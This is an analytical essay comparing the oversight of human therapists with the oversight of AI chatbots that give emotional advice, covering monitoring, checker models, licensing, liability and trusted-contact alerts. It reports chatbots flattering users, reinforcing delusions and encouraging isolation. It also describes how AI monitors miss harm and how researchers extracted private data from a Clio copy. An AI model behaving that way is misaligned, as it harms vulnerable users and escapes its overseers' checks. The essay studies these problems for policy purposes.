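A million a day is realistic for a large general assistant. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, that would make over 140 million a day. If the share is the same as in OpenAI's 2025 count, about 2 per cent of those, or nearly three million, would concern relationships and feelings.

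Full review would also need more than 10,000 clinicians reading eight hours every day. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Taking 10,000 of those providers away from patients to read transcripts would be hard to justify.

Reading one conversation in 100 is affordable, and it would work better for a chatbot than for a group of therapists because all the chatbot's users share one model. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, reviewers reading 10,000 conversations a day would see about eight such cases. They could notice a new fault within days, and the developer could correct it for everyone.

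But this sample would miss 99 per cent of the people in trouble. It would also miss harm that builds slowly if reviewers read each conversation in isolation. They would learn more by choosing fewer users and reading a month of each one's conversations, though that would intrude more on those users' privacy.

### Can one model supervise another?

To find individual users at risk, a company needs software to select conversations for a person to read. That software is increasingly another AI model, often from the same developer. The founders of the Center for Feeling Therapy, who supervised one another, had income to protect and misconduct to hide. A second model has neither, but it may miss the same problems as the first.

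Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation in 100, and a second model that checks its conversations misses one harmful conversation in ten. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, harmful advice gets past the checker in only one conversation in 1,000. But if training has led both models to treat flattery as kindness, the checker could miss nearly all the flattering advice.

The evidence suggests that a checker does better with narrow questions. GPT-4o often failed Moore and colleagues' test, yet it agreed almost perfectly with human raters when asked a specific question about a reply, such as whether the reply told the client he was alive. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers scored how delusional a user's language was and adjusted the chatbot's replies to the score, which substantially weakened the delusional spiral.

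Broader judgements are harder. The AI judge in *DelusionEval* was right 77.9 per cent of the time when it had to recognise behaviour such as exaggerating the importance of a user's ideas. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's preference model also did little to screen out answers that took over a user's judgement.

Most existing filters also target dangerous requests rather than isolation or dependence. *CompanionSim* (2026) distinguishes "red light" interventions, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, from "yellow light" warnings about isolation or dependence. A user can become isolated over many sessions without ever typing anything that would trigger a refusal. *CompanionSafe* (2026) notes that few models have yet been built to detect the relational harms of AI companions.

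A more useful checker might answer one fixed question about every conversation, such as whether the chatbot advised the user to avoid a friend or relative, and add up the answers over months. Someone outside the company could choose the question and check a sample of the answers by hand. Using another developer's model as the checker might also help, although Sterna and colleagues found that models from three different companies missed the same user's psychosis.

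The warning also has to reach someone with no stake in the outcome. Supervision at the Sullivan Institute did reveal which patients had doubts, but that information went to Saul Newton, who led the institute.

### Codes of conduct

Ethics codes did not stop Herschkopf or Hart, because a code has no effect on a therapist who ignores it until somebody complains.

The AI counterparts are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic's constitution explains how Claude should act and why.

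These documents have one advantage over a therapist's code because the developer can train the model to follow them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reported that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour. But Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

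| | Therapists' ethics codes | Model Spec and constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Professional associations | The company that makes the model |
| Who enforces it | Associations and state boards | The same company, through training and monitoring |
| Who checks compliance | Boards, usually after a complaint | Mostly the same company; outsiders can test public models |

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and the document treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what the user values.

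Therapists' codes give less weight to a client's wishes. They forbid sex with a client even if she wants it, because her dependence may have shaped the wish. A lonely user who tells a chatbot to take his side and stop mentioning his friends presents a similar problem. The model would have reasons not to comply fully, out of care for him and respect for his agency, but it has to balance them against his instruction.

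General values are also harder to audit than specific rules. An investigator can establish whether a therapist borrowed money from a client, but two reasonable people might disagree about whether a chatbot showed care. OpenAI argues for relying on values because capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Herschkopf's case partly supports this, since he looked for a gap in the specific rules to defend himself. A developer could give the model general values and also publish a short list of specific prohibitions that outsiders can test.

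### Proposals to license AI

Illinois bars AI from acting as a therapist, but a state could instead let it qualify for a licence. Brown University's *New study* (2025) reports that the researchers who studied ethical violations want standards for AI counsellors that match the "quality and rigor" of human psychotherapy. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would count an AI system as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it.

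Other proposals would license powerful models whatever people use them for. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements to a Senate committee in May 2023. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such approval would cover general-purpose assistants, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks or weapons might not test how a model talks about someone's marriage.

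Many economists are sceptical of licensing in general. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that professions use it to keep out competitors and raise their own pay. A 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing*, found that stricter licensing raised prices in nine of 11 studies but improved quality in only two of 12. A smaller supply of therapists means that people go without help. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that only 48 per cent of Americans who need mental health care get it.

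Therapists' licences may still be useful despite this evidence, because quality is hard to measure and a rare disaster such as the Center for Feeling Therapy may not show up in an average. But the therapy cases do not refute the economists, since many of the abusers had licences.

Licensing limits the supply of therapists, but one approved chatbot could serve everyone who wants it. Requiring approval for chatbots would instead reduce competition, because OpenAI or Google could afford a long approval process more easily than a small company with a specialised product. If only two or three models remained, users would find it even harder to get a second opinion.

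A regulator would also have to decide what a licence covers. A therapist is still the same person after passing an exam, but a company can replace a model within days, and Character.AI's users could create new "therapists" themselves. A licence for one version of a model would soon be out of date, and fully testing every change would delay safety fixes as well as harmful updates.

One compromise would be to require a short standard test for each update and a licence that expires. To renew the licence, the company would have to show how its chatbot has treated people over months, using a sample of real conversations. Therapists have never had to provide that kind of evidence to keep a licence.

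## Would records, complaints, liability and removal work for AI advisers?

Most therapy sessions leave no record except the therapist's notes, and Isaac Herschkopf kept no notes for some of his sessions. When a client complains, the licensing board often has to decide whose memory to trust. Chatbot companies usually store every conversation, which can settle most disputes over who said what. But these records protect users only if someone reads them, and the company largely decides who can.

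### What monitoring can find

A tape helped California prove that Joseph Hart had threatened and hit a patient at the Center for Feeling Therapy, but the state obtained it only after the Center had closed. An AI developer can have software or people check a released model's real conversations while harm is still going on. This is called deployment monitoring.

One kind of monitoring scores messages one at a time, as OpenAI's software did with Adam Raine's. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked.

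Another kind looks for patterns across many users without showing staff anyone's messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses. Suppose the company wants to know what people ask Claude about their marriages. One model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Staff might learn what share of conversations are about leaving a husband, but not who had them.

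Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, whereas having clinicians read them would cost $500,000 at the rates assumed earlier. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio sorted 94 per cent correctly. But recognising a topic is easier than judging whether advice was good, so Clio may do worse at detecting flattery or dependence.

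Monitoring can also show trends. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study conversations that users had rated, and found that potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people had started rating conversations. Even so, no licensing board has comparable figures on whether therapists in its state are getting worse.

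Privacy restrictions limited the same researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a user for months. A transcript also can't show that someone has stopped calling her friends unless she mentions it. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio never analyses a particular individual's behaviour. It could show that Claude was reinforcing delusions, but not which user needed help.

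### Looking for a rare harm

Finding that person requires a detector that flags individual conversations. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are harmful. The detector catches 90 per cent of these, about what the first screening step achieved in Sharma and colleagues' study. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations, a rate invented for this example.

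The detector then finds 900 harmful conversations and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 9,990, so only about one flag in 12 is right. The table shows how much this result depends on the rate of false alarms.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Harmful conversations found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
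| 5% | 49,950 | 900 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |

A detector can be very useful even if 11 out of 12 conversations it flags are harmless. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, clinicians would have to read 10,890 conversations a day, at a cost of about $20 million a year. They would find 900 harmful ones, compared with about 11 if they read the same number chosen at random.

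How much the false alarms matter depends on what the company does next. Showing a helpline number to 11 people who don't need it does little harm if it also reaches one who does. Calling the police on those 11 could do serious harm, so a person should check the flag first.

Frequent users would also trigger false alarms. Someone who has 30 harmless conversations in a month has a 26 per cent chance of at least one, if the errors are random. Waiting for three flags in a month would cut the chance of acting on false alarms alone to about one in 300, and still catch almost anyone who had ten harmful conversations. In practice the errors would not be random, because a novelist writing about a paranoid character might set off the detector every night. The company would also have to keep a running file on each user's state of mind, the kind of surveillance Anthropic designed Clio to avoid.

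### Letting outsiders see the records

Outside researchers have mostly had to ask users for their conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) drew on a survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to share their chats, and 130 supplied usable transcripts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from the same two apps and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real life. Donors may hold back the most revealing conversations.

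Researchers can also test an app without the company's help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion chatbots through their public interfaces, using simulated users in a suicidal crisis. Such a test can identify a dangerous app, but not the people it has already harmed.

Anthropic tried a third approach in spring 2026. It let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use Clio to investigate their own questions, each across about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the company could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop the teams from publishing inconvenient findings. This is better than relying on studies the company chooses to do itself.

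The pilot still falls well short of an inspection. The teams saw only categories and percentages, so they could not check whether Claude had sorted a conversation correctly. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Anthropic's data. None of the three projects was about dependence or delusion. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and can decide not to repeat it.

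Sharing even summaries carries some risk. An outside audit of the pilot did not identify any users, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute in *CLIOPATRA* that this proves the summaries are safe. They extracted medical histories from up to 65 per cent of invented patient chats in a local copy of Clio, though they did not attack the live system. Their result is a reason to limit who gets the data and what recipients may publish, but a regulator investigating a death would still need to read the actual conversations.

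### Who could report harm

Few harmed clients complain about their therapists, and chatbot users may have even less reason to. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had apparently acted on a false belief still held it and expressed no regret, so these users would not go to a complaints office.

Relatives are more likely than the user to notice a problem. They can see that a man has stopped sleeping or thinks his mother is spying on him, but they usually can't see his conversations with the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's heirs sued OpenAI only after her son had killed her. A therapist who treats a chatbot user can ask about the chatbot and, with the patient's permission, read the transcripts. But mental health licensing boards can't discipline a chatbot, so a therapist who found a problem would have no obvious place to report it in most states.

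AI companies are often the first to have evidence of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommended that they give independent researchers and public health authorities anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases in which nobody was hurt. The paper's own researchers had to find cases by appealing to users through channels with limited reach.

Under a similar rule, American drug makers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration without first establishing that the drug caused them, and a report does not count as an admission that it did. Doctors and patients can report too. One suicide among a drug's users proves very little, but 40 reports of the same unusual reaction give the agency a reason to investigate.

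For chatbots, the rule would need a trigger that the company can observe, because it may never learn that a user has died. The rule could, for example, require a report whenever a human reviewer confirms that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or endorsed a dangerous delusion. Families, hospitals and therapists could report separately to the same public body.

Such reports would not rank companies fairly, because a company that monitored carefully or had more users would find more cases and look worse. A regulator would therefore have to examine how each company searches for harm, or the rule would reward companies for not searching.

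### Trusted contacts

Reporting to a regulator is too slow to help someone in immediate danger. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users name one person it may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. The chosen person has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the user's words.

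The human check deals with the false alarms, and leaving out the transcript protects much of the user's privacy. But the user has to set up the feature beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor her editor had ever seen a notice about it. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that adoption was "good", but gave no figures.

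Suicide prevention experts were divided. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose charity runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, said that members had asked for something like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. These people may therefore be the least willing to name anyone.

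Wider adoption would also require many more reviewers. If 5 per cent of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning had named a contact, staff would have about 8,600 cases a day to review. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take around 90 full-time staff, and more if the software raises many false alarms.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that the feature works only on personal accounts, so it does not cover a student who uses ChatGPT through a university. It is also limited to self-harm, so it would not alert anyone to a man whose delusions had turned him against his mother, or to a user who was slowly dropping all her friends.

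OpenAI sends alerts about teenagers to the parent or guardian whose account is linked to theirs. This would probably help most families, but some children are in danger from their parents. Police arrested both Jodi Hildebrandt and the mother of the children found at her house. If one of those children had told a chatbot he wanted to die, an alert to his mother would have gone to one of the people hurting him. A gay teenager whose parents don't know he is gay may also stop confiding in the chatbot if he expects it to contact them.

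Adults can choose a friend instead of a relative, which makes the feature safer for them. But a member of the Sullivan Institute would probably have named a flatmate, who might have told her therapist. Teenagers could at least be allowed to name a second adult, such as a school counsellor, and staff could decide whom to contact when the conversation suggests abuse at home. Staff would then have to judge a family from a few messages, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

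These features also make conversations less private. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, reports that OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company share user information without consent for legal or safety reasons. Therapists may also break confidentiality in emergencies, but they usually explain the rules to clients at the start of treatment.

### Malpractice and product liability

A client can win a malpractice suit only if the therapist owed her a duty of care. This is rarely disputed, because a therapist takes on that duty by accepting a client. Other therapists can testify about the standard of care, as the two professors did in defence of the Center's therapists.

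A chatbot belongs to no profession, so a court would need another standard to judge it by. The court might compare the chatbot with its competitors, with the developer's own published rules or with a human professional. If every company's chatbot flatters users, none would fail a comparison with its competitors. A lawsuit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* relies partly on the comparison with a human professional. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive.

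A product liability claim doesn't require proof of what a competent professional would have done. Under California law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, courts consider whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had no feasible alternative to the flattering update of April 2025, because it restored the earlier version in about a day.

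| | Malpractice | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the injured person must prove | A duty, care below the professional standard, and resulting injury | A defect and resulting injury, but not carelessness |
| Typical evidence | Testimony from other professionals, session notes | Transcripts, test results, safer designs |
| Harm usually covered | Physical, emotional and some financial harm | Mainly physical injury |
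| Main difficulty with a chatbot | No agreed professional standard | Courts may treat the chatbot as a service |

The third row matters for people who are harmed but don't die. A woman whose therapist turned her against her husband could sue for the emotional harm, but if a chatbot did the same, product liability would probably not help her, because it seldom compensates people for distress without physical injury. Lawsuits therefore put more pressure on companies to prevent suicides than to keep users from gradually losing friends and family.

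Even after a death, the family has to prove what caused it. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit by the parents of a man named Shamblin, which quotes months of his conversations with ChatGPT. His parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, that he then became dependent on it and severely depressed, and that it romanticised suicide in a four-hour conversation before he died. The transcripts can prove what ChatGPT wrote, but they are weaker evidence that he would have lived if it had written something else, and OpenAI can dispute every step of the parents' account. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, also predicts that the negligence claims will depend on proving causation.

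Courts had settled little of this by late 2026. The judge in Megan Garcia's case treated Character.AI's app as a product for some claims, but the Minnesota article notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, so other judges may not follow her. The federal ruling in the suit over Suzanne Adams's death did not address whether software is a product or a service.

The law on warning outsiders is clearer for therapists than for chatbot companies. In 1976 California's highest court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty rests on the therapist's special relationship with the patient. OpenAI denies having any such duty to the victims of the Florida State University shooting. If courts extended the *Tarasoff* rule to chatbot companies, they would have to decide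 whether a company knows of a threat when its software flags one, given how many flags are false.

### The insurers

The Center's insurers paid former patients money that the therapists might not have had, but they also shielded the therapists from much of the cost. Insurers can restore some financial pressure on therapists by charging more after a claim or refusing to renew a policy. Many malpractice policies also cap or exclude cover for sexual misconduct, which stops insurers from subsidising abuse but can leave victims with less compensation.

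An insurer could ask a chatbot company for its test results and monitoring data before selling it a policy, and charge more if the app sent pleading messages to users who tried to leave. This would give the company a financial reason to look for harm before anyone sued. It would work best for risks that insurers can price. The risk from a new model used by hundreds of millions of people is hard to price because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer might exclude it from the policy.

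Insurance matters most when the company has little money. Character.AI went bankrupt, and anyone it harmed who had not yet settled may have to compete with its other creditors. The followers of "Dr. Tim", the psychologist who let his policy lapse, had the same difficulty. A state could require companion apps to carry insurance, though small companies would find it harder to afford than OpenAI would.

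### Ending the relationship

A therapist who loses a licence can keep working as a coach, as Richard Corriere did. A company can replace a model for everyone, and users of its app can't follow the old one elsewhere. Removal is therefore much more effective for AI, but it also takes the adviser away from people who depended on it and were doing well.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code addresses this problem for individual clients. Psychologists should end treatment that is not helping or is doing harm. They should normally discuss the ending with the client first and suggest other providers where appropriate. They may stop without doing so if the client, or someone close to the client, threatens them. Psychologists must also make reasonable plans for their clients' care in case they themselves fall ill, die or move away.

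When a licensing board removes a human therapist, patients do not always get the gentle ending that the code describes either. New York gave Herschkopf five days to surrender his licence, which left little time to arrange care for anyone still seeing him.

A chatbot company could follow most of the code. It could give users notice, which Replika's users did not get in 2023. It could also plan for its own bankruptcy and let users save their conversations, which Character.AI's users would have found useful.

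*Large Language Lovers* (2026) used interviews, a survey and Reddit posts to study people who treat ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots as companions. It describes how they try to recover a companion after the company changes the system, and its authors want companies to provide more stability. That is reasonable for changes a company makes to save money or improve its coding tools, but an urgent safety fix shouldn't be delayed to give users time to adjust.

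Fixing the dangerous part of a chatbot while keeping its personality would sometimes reduce the distress, but not when the personality is the problem. A user who loved GPT-4o because it always took her side would notice when it stopped, even if OpenAI carefully kept its tone and jokes.

### Models that nobody can recall

Removal works only if the company controls every copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models, which include versions of Llama and Gemma, let anyone download the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. If a developer later finds that one of these models reinforces users' delusions, it can release a better version and stop distributing the old one, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

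Deployment monitoring also fails when someone runs a model at home, because the developer doesn't receive the conversations. Nobody can flag a message, alert a contact or see that thousands of users have the same problem. The developer could issue a public warning, but it would not know which users were affected.

Open weights also benefit the people this harms and those who study them. A user with a private copy can keep a companion even if the company closes, and no buyer of the company gets the conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used open models on the researchers' own machines to analyse donated chats, to avoid sending people's secrets to an AI company. A ban on open weights would take away these benefits and do nothing about copies already in circulation.

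A state attorney general could still sue a company that builds an app on one of these models, or ask a court to shut the app down, whoever made the model. The company might then put the same model into a new app under a new name, much as therapists have moved into coaching. A court order that also covered the owners and the harmful behaviour would make this harder.
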